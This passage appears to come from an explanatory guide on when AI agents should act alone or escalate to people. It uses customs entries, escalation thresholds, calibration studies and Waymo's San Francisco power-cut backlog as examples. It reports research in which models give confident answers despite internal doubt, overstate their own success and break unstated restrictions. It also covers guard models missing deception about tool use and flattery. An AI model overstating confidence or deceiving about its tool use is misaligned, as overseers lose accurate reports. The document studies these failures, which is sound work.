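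The results ranged from nearly perfect on some datasets to nearly zero on others. Larger versions of Meta's Llama model did hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined to answer 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, even though the training improved their accuracy on answerable questions. They sometimes gave a definite final answer after written reasoning that included doubts. On questions whose answers had changed since training, more accurate models tended to be worse at declining. This is worrying for customs, where duties can change from one month to the next.

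The models dated from 2024 and early 2025. Another model classified each response as declining or not, and it matched human labels 88% of the time on a sample, so small differences between models mean little. The most practical finding is that a system prompt describing when to decline made both ordinary and reasoning models decline more often, without making them refuse many more answerable questions.

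*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem has no solution without indicating this in their answers. If that holds for agents, software that reads a model's internal numbers could catch when an agent's answer is too confident. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) uses such internal signals to decide whether a request falls within an agent's restricted scope.

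### Do agents ask for help when they need it?

An agent has more opportunities than a chatbot to discover that something is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) studied this with 300 software and database tasks containing 1,131 gaps. For example, one database task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question addressed a real gap. This table shows the results for the 150 database tasks, where a task counts as solved if at least one of the agent's three attempts succeeded.

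| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

When models had to ask, none solved more than 9.4% of the software tasks or asked about more than 36.2% of the gaps. The solve rate dropped this far partly because each task had three to five gaps and Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve without asking, so an agent that left one question unasked usually failed. For a broker, the share of gaps an agent asked about is more informative than the share of tasks it solved.

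Many of the gaps also became visible only after work began. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could just read the task. A customs check that runs only when a shipment arrives would probably have a similar weakness. The agent may discover the drone's radio only when it opens a data sheet to find the weight, so the broker should repeat the check before filing.

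In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred different parts of the instructions for 48 tasks. They combined five models with four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and manage its work, and recorded 20,160 runs. Agents finished 77.0% of runs with complete instructions and 77.5% when the instructions omitted restrictions, such as which data the agent was allowed to open. None of the finished runs in the second group complied with the missing restrictions. It's harsh to fail an agent for breaking a rule it never received, but a broker that omits a rule can't rely on the agent to ask about it.

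Across all the incomplete instructions, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth. The harness made more difference than the model, so a broker that changes harnesses should retest whether the agent asks for help.

Models also differ in how often they ask for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each of office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), which covers 6,750 episodes with five models, some agents put an object in the wrong box without asking for the missing sorting rule.

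Newer models still have this problem. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for users with different habits. When a user's request for information left out a requirement, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Across all models, only 24% of the 609 questions asked were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated.

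Training can help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions about information that was actually missing, and it solved more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) also reports large improvements from training models to decide when to escalate. But these results concern missing information and likely errors rather than unfamiliar cases. An agent could learn to ask about every missing fiber weight and still file the drones as sprayers, because nothing on the invoice looks missing.

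### Why most flagged cases are familiar

When unfamiliar cases are rare, even a good detector can send people mostly familiar ones. Suppose 2% of 10,000 shipments are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the familiar ones. It catches 180 of the 200 unfamiliar shipments, misses 20, and flags 490 familiar ones. Only 27% of the 670 shipments sent to people are unfamiliar.

With a stricter threshold, a larger share of the flagged cases are unfamiliar, but the system misses more unfamiliar cases. This table compares the example threshold with two others, all invented. The expected errors use the same rates as the earlier error sum. The agent gets 0.5% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar cases wrong, and people get 2% of the cases sent to them wrong.

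| Familiar cases flagged | Unfamiliar cases caught | Sent to people | Unfamiliar share of those | Unfamiliar cases missed | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | — | 200 | 109 |
| 1% | 60% | 218 | 55% | 80 | 77 |
| 5% | 90% | 670 | 27% | 20 | 66 |
| 20% | 98% | 2,156 | 9% | 4 | 84 |

A manager who judged the detector by the share of its warnings that were right would choose the 1% threshold, although it leads to 11 more errors than the 5% threshold. At 20%, the detector misses almost no unfamiliar shipments, but total errors rise again because people handle almost 2,000 familiar shipments that the agent would have handled more accurately.

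If only 0.2% of shipments were unfamiliar, the same detector would catch 18 of 20 but also flag 499 familiar ones, so fewer than 4% of its warnings would be right.

### What no detector can learn in general

The 90% catch rate in this example is the hardest number for a broker to obtain. The broker can measure false escalations on familiar entries, but it needs unfamiliar ones to measure the catch rate. It could treat a known product as new by removing all garden hoses from the stored entries and checking how many hoses the detector flags. This is a sensible test, but it measures only the catch rate for hoses.

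Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, prove that this limitation is fundamental. They call detection learnable if some procedure, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best detector available to it for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar cases under consideration. If nothing restricts those combinations, no procedure can do this, except in the trivial situation where it has only one way of separating the cases to choose from.

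One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar cases can overlap. In the earlier T-shirt example, adult and baby shirts matched on every attribute the broker had listed, so a detector that sees only those attributes has to treat them alike. The best treatment depends on how many baby shirts will arrive, which the detector can't learn from any number of adult shirts.

Fang and colleagues also show that detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar cases never overlap. For example, the broker might have 10,000 entries for garden sprayers but none for a sprayer worn as a backpack. Backpack sprayers may be a familiar product that happened not to come up, or they may be something new. The entries fit both possibilities, so the detector has to assume which products without entries count as familiar. More entries can settle the question for backpack sprayers, but there will always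 be other products without entries.

This proof covers detectors of limited complexity that can still accept infinitely many cases as familiar. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that removing the limit on complexity doesn't help. Ranking cases from most to least unusual, instead of deciding yes or no, doesn't help either, according to *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a longer version of Fang and colleagues' paper.

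Detectors can still work under some conditions despite the theorems. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is learnable if unfamiliar cases always lie at least some minimum distance from familiar ones. If the familiar cases also fit within a region of limited size, one can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. They suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data often have properties like these. Fang and colleagues also find that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from familiar ones in content and style, but warn against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

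For the customs office, the minimum distance refers to how much the documents differ. The documents for a drone with a full data sheet are probably far from those for a T-shirt. But if the supplier calls the drone a sprayer, its documents may be no distance from those for tractor-mounted sprayers, and then no analysis of the invoice can tell them apart. The broker would need other information, such as a product photograph or the manufacturer's website.

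### Why practitioners use detectors anyway

Even a weak detector can reduce errors. In the example with 10,000 shipments, flagging 5% of the familiar ones adds about 7 expected errors, because people are less accurate than the agent on those. Each unfamiliar shipment caught removes 0.28 expected errors, so the detector reduces the total if it catches more than about 13% of the unfamiliar shipments. Whether the reduction justifies paying people to handle almost 500 extra entries depends on what a mistake costs.

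Novelty detectors can also help catch problems that other checks miss. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) studied guard models, which are classifiers that look for unsafe behavior by a language model. They often failed on kinds of misbehavior that weren't in their training data. In one example, the training data contained only successful function calls. Adding a novelty detector improved the detection of unseen problems across seven test sets, including deception about tool use and extreme flattery of users.

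The broker can combine the four methods in the same way, escalating a shipment if any one of them flags it. If two methods each missed half of the unfamiliar shipments independently, together they would miss a quarter. In practice they would probably miss more, because a misleading invoice can cause both to miss the same shipment. False escalations also add up, so two conformal tests that each flag 1% of familiar shipments could together flag as many as 2%.

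The broker still can't tell from any of this how many unfamiliar shipments get through, and checking a small sample of completed entries may not reveal it either. In the example, the agent completes 9,330 shipments, 20 of them unfamiliar. A random sample of 300 has about an even chance of containing none of those 20.

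## How sure must the agent be before it acts alone on a familiar case?

A familiar shipment can still be hard to classify. Suppose the agent reports a 96% chance that its code for the "cotton blend" T-shirts is right. Whether it should file the entry depends on how serious a mistake would be and how often the agent is actually right when it reports 96%.

### When a review is worth its cost

Chow's rule, which he worked out for machines that read characters, compares two costs. The operator should escalate a case if

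**chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a review**

Suppose a wrong entry costs $500 in corrections, delays and penalties, and a clerk's review costs $10. The agent should then escalate any entry with more than a 2% chance of error ($10/$500). Filing the blended shirts at 96% confidence would cost $20 on average in errors, so a clerk should check them.

Clerks make mistakes too. If they get 1% of the entries they review wrong, a review costs $10 plus another $5 in expected errors, and the threshold rises to 15/500 = 3%. In general,

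**threshold = cost of a review / cost of an error + the reviewer's error rate**

The threshold falls when nobody can undo the damage. Suppose a wrong entry for cut flowers would hold them at the airport until they wilt, a loss of $20,000. The $10 review is only 0.05% of that loss, so adding the clerk's 1% error rate gives a threshold of 1.05%. The threshold can't go below 1%, because the clerk would then be reviewing entries that the agent is less likely to get wrong. The broker can reduce the risk by improving the review. If a second clerk costs another $10 and the two together get only 0.1% of entries wrong, the expected cost of handing over an entry falls from $210 to $40.

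| Entry | Cost of an error | Cost of a review | Reviewers' error rate | Escalate above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts, perfect clerk | $500 | $10 | 0% | 2% |
| T-shirts | $500 | $10 | 1% | 3% |
| Cut flowers | $20,000 | $10 | 1% | 1.05% |
| Cut flowers, two clerks | $20,000 | $20 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

These costs are invented. One agent can use all of these thresholds, since the version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of a review, relative to that of an error, differ from case to case. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for agents, also considers whether an action is reversible. If it is and some doubt remains, the agent may go ahead and notify an operator, but if the action needs human judgment, the agent pauses and creates a review task.

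The agent needs to know whether its chance of error is above or below the threshold, but not the exact figure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a 20% threshold, where a model that is more than 80% likely to be right should answer, whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule, which uses such a threshold, is optimal only with exact probabilities, and that nobody has these in practice.

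### Error rate against automation share

An operator who doesn't trust the probabilities can still use them to rank cases. In selective prediction, the system acts only on cases where its confidence reaches a threshold. The two standard measures are the share of cases it acts on and its error rate on those cases.

*GLiDE* (2026), which describes a small, fast decision model, distinguishes a confidence threshold from training a model to answer "I don't know". An operator can change the threshold at any time, whereas the model learns to give that answer from its training examples. A system can use both.

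A stricter threshold usually lowers both measures. The operator can plot one against the other for every threshold and choose a point on the resulting curve. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) reports three points on such a curve for a group of language models that discuss a question and then either answer or defer. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. The last column follows from the other figures.

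| Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Error rate on the questions added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32.8% | 97.9% | 0.7% | — |
| 54.9% | 96.3% | 2.1% | about 6% |
| 65.6% | 95.1% | 3.2% | about 10% |

Chow's threshold applies to the last column. A threshold of 7% rules out the bottom row, even though its average error rate is 4.9%, because answers to the questions it adds are wrong about 10% of the time. Chow showed in 1970 that on a plot of errors against rejections, both as shares of all cases, the slope at any point equals the threshold there. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) rederives this result.

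A stricter threshold can reduce automation without improving accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the same system was 83.5% accurate when it answered only the 7.2% of questions it was most confident about, and 86.9% accurate when it answered 53.7%.

### Does 96% mean 96%?

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, when it reports 90% confidence, it gets about 90 of every 100 cases right. To sort cases, it must also be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which researchers call discrimination. An agent that reports 99% on every T-shirt entry and gets 99% right is perfectly calibrated, but a broker can't use its confidence to find the mistakes. Researchers often measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than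 guessing.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 100 difficult software repairs. A model wrote each repair, and a second agent built on the same model inspected it and estimated its chance of being correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Chance of ranking a success above a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
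| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The overconfidence is the easier problem to fix. Kaddour and colleagues applied a standard correction that brought GPT's estimates almost exactly into line with its success rate. But such a correction only rescales the estimates and leaves the cases in the same order, so the estimates still barely distinguished GPT's good repairs from its bad ones.

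Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking it whether the repair was correct, also reduced overconfidence. For Claude and Gemini, it also seemed to improve how they ranked the tasks, though 100 tasks were too few to be sure. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before seeing the repair than after, but this difference was also within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer. A neatly completed customs entry could reassure a reviewer in the same way.

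*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also found that every model tested was overconfident, and that several became more so as they worked through a long task. The models chose which tasks to attempt roughly rationally, given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools such as web search make agents overconfident because the results are noisy, which is a concern for an agent that searches for customs rulings.

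Among the 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, the confidence estimates of recent ones were noticeably better calibrated, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination improved on customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, a set of research tasks that involve browsing and handling files, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones.

Training can improve both, at least in small models. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model for predicting at each step whether its whole attempt would succeed. In a simulated household, the average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 points to under 12. The model had mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence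 Calibration*, left the agent unchanged and trained a simple separate model on features of its whole run. This model gave better confidence estimates than their baselines on eight benchmarks.

Most of these tasks are much harder than T-shirt entries. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that larger models are overconfident mainly on difficult tasks, so an agent's confidence may well be more accurate for shirts than for software repairs. But a broker with a 3% threshold needs to tell entries with a 1% chance of error from those with a 5% chance. Experiments in which agents fail most of the time provide little evidence about such small differences, so the broker will have to measure the agent's errors on its own entries.

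### A threshold with a guarantee

*Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a way to choose a threshold that works even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. The broker needs entries that have known correct answers and that nobody used to train or adjust the agent. Before looking at the results, it lists the thresholds to try, from strictest to loosest. At each one, it counts the entries the agent would keep and the errors among them, then calculates the upper bound on the error rate as in the earlier section on proving a class. It stops at the first threshold whose bound exceeds the limit and uses the one before.

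Suppose the broker has 1,000 labelled entries, a limit of 1% and a confidence level of 95%.

| Agent files alone at or above | Entries kept | Errors | Upper bound on the error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 350 | 0 | 0.85% | Passes |
| 99% | 600 | 1 | 0.79% | Passes |
| 98% | 700 | 3 | 1.1% | Fails, so the broker stops |
| 97% | 850 | 3 | 0.91% | Not tested |

The broker sets the threshold at 99%, and the agent files about 60% of entries alone. The threshold passes only narrowly. With two errors among the 600 instead of one, the observed error rate would be only 0.33%, but the bound would be about 1.05% and the threshold would fail.

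The 97% row would pass, but the broker can't skip to it. If some thresholds on the list have true error rates above 1%, the broker can choose one of them only after the first of these passes the test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The chance of choosing a bad threshold is at most 5%, however long the list is. Testing 50 classes separately required a stricter confidence level for each, but this test doesn't because it stops at the first failure. The list should start with a threshold that keeps a few hundred entries, since even a flawless record on fewer than 299 entries can't pass a 1% limit.

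A simpler method is to choose the loosest threshold at which the observed error rate is below the limit. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) compared the two methods on a different task, judging which of two summaries people would prefer. They wanted the model judge to agree with people at least 90% of the time on the pairs it decided. They set the thresholds on 500 labelled pairs and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data.

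| Method | Pairs decided | Splits in which agreement reached 90% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 decides if it is at least 90% confident | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, loosest threshold with observed disagreement below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Strict-to-loose test, with three models | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Jung and colleagues aimed for success in 90% of splits. The threshold based on the observed rate failed in about half of them because it puts that rate right at the limit, and sampling error then leaves the true rate above the limit about as often as below it. The guarantee reduced automation by only two percentage points in this comparison, although the system in the last row also used a better measure of confidence, which had a model imitate several human judges and measured how far the imitations agreed.

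That system first asked a cheap model, then GPT-3.5 and finally GPT-4, moving on only when the previous model wasn't confident enough. A broker could try a stronger model in the same way before paying a clerk. The models are old, but the method doesn't depend on them. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, applied Learn then Test to small models that make quick yes-or-no decisions, some of which their developers advertise as well calibrated. Simpler ways of setting the threshold exceeded the error limit in about half of the settings, compared with 7.8% for Learn then Test. The confidence of one of the advertised models was off by an average of 3 points on one dataset and 29 on another.

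The test assumes that the labelled cases are independent. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge whether an agent completed its task and leave doubtful runs to people. In one collection, with eight attempts at each of 32 tasks, the standard calculation approved a threshold that automated 98% of the judgments. When Gan and colleagues resampled the tasks, the error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the samples instead of the intended 5%.

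They fixed this by drawing whole tasks at random instead of single runs when estimating the uncertainty. A broker whose entries come from a few suppliers could likewise draw all of a supplier's entries together. The fix is an approximation, supported by simulations and fresh data instead of a proof. With it, their trained judge could handle 30% of the judgments on one of the two main collections and 59% on the other, at an error limit of 10%, which is ten times the limit in the T-shirt example.

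### Robots, phones and X-rays

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) had already used a related guarantee to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. In its method, KnowNo, a language model proposes several possible actions, and conformal prediction, from the same family of methods as the earlier test with 999 entries, removes the implausible ones. If one action remains, the robot performs it. Otherwise, it asks a person. For example, if there are two bowls and the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, it should ask which one. A customs agent that worked this way would file the cotton shirts if only 6109.10 remained, and ask about the blended ones if 6109.90 also remained.

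*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests each threshold by whether the robot succeeds at the whole task, just as a broker has to judge whole entries.

*CORA* (2026) uses another method, conformal risk control, for agents that operate a phone. It chooses the loosest threshold that satisfies

**(harmful actions the agent would have carried out + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit**

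where n is the number of labelled actions. This looks much more generous than Learn then Test. With 999 labelled entries and a 1% limit, the broker could accept nine errors. But the formula divides by all the entries, including those that go to a person. If the agent keeps 600 of the 999 and gets nine wrong, its error rate on the entries it files is 1.5%. *CORA* describes a 1% limit as meaning that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average, which is stronger than what the formula guarantees.

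The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of labelled cases the broker might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too loose. Learn then Test limits how often that happens. Conformal risk control is still a reasonable choice for someone who cares about the total number of errors, as in the earlier error sum, rather than the agent's own record.

*CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used conformal risk control to set a separate threshold for each of 14 chest X-ray findings. For each finding, the limit was that no more than 5% of all cases could be both accepted and wrong. A plain confidence threshold that automated about the same share of cases overall exceeded this limit on at least seven findings. For pneumonia, 7.5% of all cases were both accepted and wrong under the plain threshold, compared with 4.6% under CRC-Router.

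### What the guarantee leaves out

A valid guarantee, like the test of a broad class, can miss a small group of cases that the agent handles badly. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk as the loss averaged over all the cases a system might receive, so a class with 1% of the traffic and a 50% error rate adds only half a percentage point to the overall error rate. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) write in *Assured Autonomy* that the safety of AI in business operations is "rarely about being right on average".

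Separate thresholds for each class, like those for the X-rays, solve this if somebody has identified the class. Each class then needs a few hundred labelled entries of its own.

The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. Agreement with people still reached the target in more than 90% of runs. But if the duty on T-shirts changes overnight, the agent may stay 99% confident and get every entry wrong. The guarantee also doesn't cover unfamiliar cases such as the drones, so the agent needs the detectors from the previous section as well as the threshold.

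### Where the person is better than the agent

The rule at the start of this section used one error rate for the clerk, but people find some entries harder than others too. In learning to defer, a system estimates for each case how likely the agent and the person are to get it wrong. With a $500 error and a $10 review, it should escalate if

**agent's chance of error − person's chance of error > 2%**

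Suppose the agent and the clerk each have a 5% chance of misclassifying a mixed-fiber sweater because the documents are unclear. Under the 3% threshold, the agent would send the entry to the clerk, whose review would cost $10 and be no more accurate. On an entry for handmade rugs, the agent has a 2.8% chance of error, but the clerk used to import rugs and has only a 0.2% chance. Under the same threshold, the agent would file this entry itself, even though the clerk's review is worth paying for. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) cites papers on learning to defer, including some on choosing among several experts, which would suit an office where one clerk knows food and another knows electronics.

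The data is hard to get. Most brokers would treat their clerks' codes as the correct answers, which makes the clerks' measured error rate zero. To find out where clerks are worse than the agent, somebody else has to classify a sample of the same entries without seeing either answer. The sample has to include easy entries that the agent would normally keep, and enough entries from each clerk to detect a difference of two percentage points. A small office may never have that many, so a single error rate for all its clerks is probably the best it can do.

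## What happens when a case is handed to a person?

When the agent escalates the "cotton blend" T-shirts, the shipment sits at the port without an entry until somebody acts on it. The escalation is worthwhile only if a clerk reaches the case in time and decides it better than the agent would have.

### Stopping and passing on the case

The agent should stop before it does anything hard to undo. For the T-shirts, it should save the entry as a draft so the clerk can still choose either code.

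*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses "escalation" only for a pause that the agent starts because of something about the case. It uses "checkpoint" for a pause at a fixed step in every case. A checkpoint stops the agent even when it is confidently wrong, so a broker might put one before any duty payment above $50,000. But it also stops all the easy cases that reach that step.

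The clerk then needs to know why the agent stopped. According to AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, a request for review should describe the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and what the agent has done so far. A note that reads only "low confidence" leaves the clerk to start from the beginning. The two shipments from earlier sections might produce these requests:

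| | Cotton-blend T-shirts | Crop-spraying drone |
|---|---|---|
| State | Draft saved; nothing filed or paid | Draft saved; nothing filed or paid |
| Reason for stopping | The invoice doesn't give the fiber weights | No tested shipment resembles this one |
| Evidence | Invoice line, the two possible codes, the supplier's past entries | Data sheet, photograph, the closest tested products |
| Owner | A named clerk who handles textiles | A named specialist in electronics |
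| Deadline | Tomorrow at 4 p.m., before storage charges begin | In three days |
| If nobody answers | A second clerk takes over; the entry stays unfiled | The supervisor takes over; the entry stays unfiled |

Each case should have one owner, because clerks who share an inbox can each assume that another is handling it. AWS warns that an agent can stall indefinitely if its request has no time limit, and recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. This is a vendor's advice with no test results behind it, but it takes little effort to follow.

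### When waiting does harm

For T-shirts, leaving the entry unfiled is a reasonable default. If storage costs $25 a day, a day's delay is much cheaper than a $500 error. For cut flowers, leaving the entry unfiled can lose the whole shipment, so the broker has to arrange an alternative in advance. It could have the agent phone a duty clerk at night, or order cold storage, which gives the clerk another day or two before anyone has to commit to a code.

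Stopping can also endanger other people. A car that waits for help in the middle of a junction may be safe for its passenger but block an ambulance. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state an automated vehicle should retreat to. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car hasn't reached this condition if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. For four years he has been pushing for the SAE standard to set a minimum for what counts.

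The clerk should start with the cases where each minute of review saves the most money, rather than taking them in order of arrival. Suppose a flower shipment loses $5,000 in value for each day it waits and takes 20 minutes to review, while delaying a T-shirt shipment costs $25 per day and its review takes 5 minutes. For each day of delay prevented, a minute spent on the flowers saves $250, compared with $5 for the shirts. The clerk should therefore review the flowers first, even though four shirt shipments would take the same time. The shirts still need a deadline, or a steady supply of flowers could keep them waiting forever.

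### A backlog that takes 45 days to clear

Suppose a large broker's staff can handle 1,100 escalated cases a day and normally receive 1,000. Then a tariff rule changes, and the agent escalates 2,000 a day for five days. The backlog grows by 900 a day and reaches 4,500. After the surge, the staff have time for only 100 old cases a day, so they need another 45 days to catch up. In general,

**days to catch up = days of surge × (arrivals in the surge − capacity) / (capacity − normal arrivals)**

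Small changes in capacity make a big difference:

| Cases staff can handle per day | Backlog after five days | Days to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | Never |
| 1,050 | 4,750 | 95 |
| 1,100 | 4,500 | 45 |
| 1,200 | 4,000 | 20 |
| 1,500 | 2,500 | 5 |

With a capacity of 1,100, a case that arrives at the end of the surge waits about four days if staff work in order of arrival. The average wait over all 50 days is about two days. One bad week would therefore cause an office that normally answers within hours to miss many of its deadlines for seven weeks.

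Unfamiliar cases don't arrive independently. A new duty on textiles, for example, makes every textile shipment unfamiliar on the same morning. A manager who looks only at ordinary days could easily miss this and think that enough staff to review 1,100 cases a day is plenty. It would be if each of the broker's 20,000 daily shipments had an independent 5% chance of escalation. The daily number of escalations would then usually be within about 60 of 1,000. It would exceed 1,100 less than one day in a thousand and practically never reach 2,000.

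The shared cause also makes the backlog easier to clear. If 5,000 extra shipments are waiting because of the same new duty, a specialist can work out once how it applies, and clerks can use the answer for the whole group. The queue has to record why the agent escalated each case so that someone can see that all 5,000 raise the same question. Monitoring the length of the approval queue, as AWS recommends, isn't enough to show this.

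Until the backlog is gone, it may be right to let the agent keep more of the ordinary ambiguous entries, provided its estimates are still accurate. If a T-shirt entry has to wait four days at $25 a day, a review costs $110 instead of $10, and under the cost rule from the previous section, the threshold for escalation rises from a 3% chance of error to 23%. But the agent's estimates are probably not accurate for the entries that caused the surge, because the rule those estimates depend on has changed.

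Automation doesn't necessarily leave staff with spare time for a surge either, as the nearly constant human workload at UPS showed.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, including those on routes used by Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation spiked and created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

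The cars handled the outage at first. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product for driving behavior, later told city supervisors that problems arose as the outage lasted into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. More and more cars reached junctions where the traffic lights were out and requested checks from the same remote staff.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with a state regulator in February, adds figures that Waymo had left out of its blog post but had since disclosed to the regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, an average of almost two per car. In 96% of them, the car eventually drove on. That leaves up to 64 cases in which somebody had to fetch the car.

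Many of the requests were probably false escalations, since the cars already had a rule for dark signals and usually drove on in the end. Waymo doesn't report how many requests it received or how often remote staff told a car to do something different, so nobody outside the company can check this. Waymo describes the confirmations as a precaution from its early deployment that had worked in smaller outages. An unnecessary request takes only a few seconds of a remote worker's time when few cars are on the road, but it can delay a necessary one when hundreds of cars send requests at once.

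The consequences reached people who weren't using Waymo. SFMTA reports that a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters on their way to the substation had to move another. Waymo's hotline for emergency services was supposed to let them bypass the queue of waiting cars, but it had a queue too. City dispatchers made 31 calls to it, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of them on hold.

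Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., yet the city received the most reports about its cars between 6 and 8 p.m. Turning away new passengers didn't remove the cars already waiting. The city had some warning of this problem from an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

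Smith suspected that the queue was poorly managed, though he called this speculation. He had seen inadequate systems elsewhere in the industry for ranking and assigning requests when there are too many for remote staff to handle, and thought this could make delays grow even faster than a staff shortage would. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote staff would have had to free them in the right order. Fortune (2025) reported a similar view from Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

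Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This is similar to having the broker's specialist answer one question for 5,000 shipments. It should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks, so it is an improvement only if the cars handle those junctions correctly.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologized and described further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a system for ranking problems by urgency, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The company declined to reveal its ratio of remote staff to cars or say when it would increase its capacity. Without those figures, the supervisors couldn't do the backlog calculation above for the next outage.

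### Do people notice the agent's mistakes?

A person can be sent the right question, answer it promptly and still get it wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus and sent remote staff a query about whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a remote worker in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

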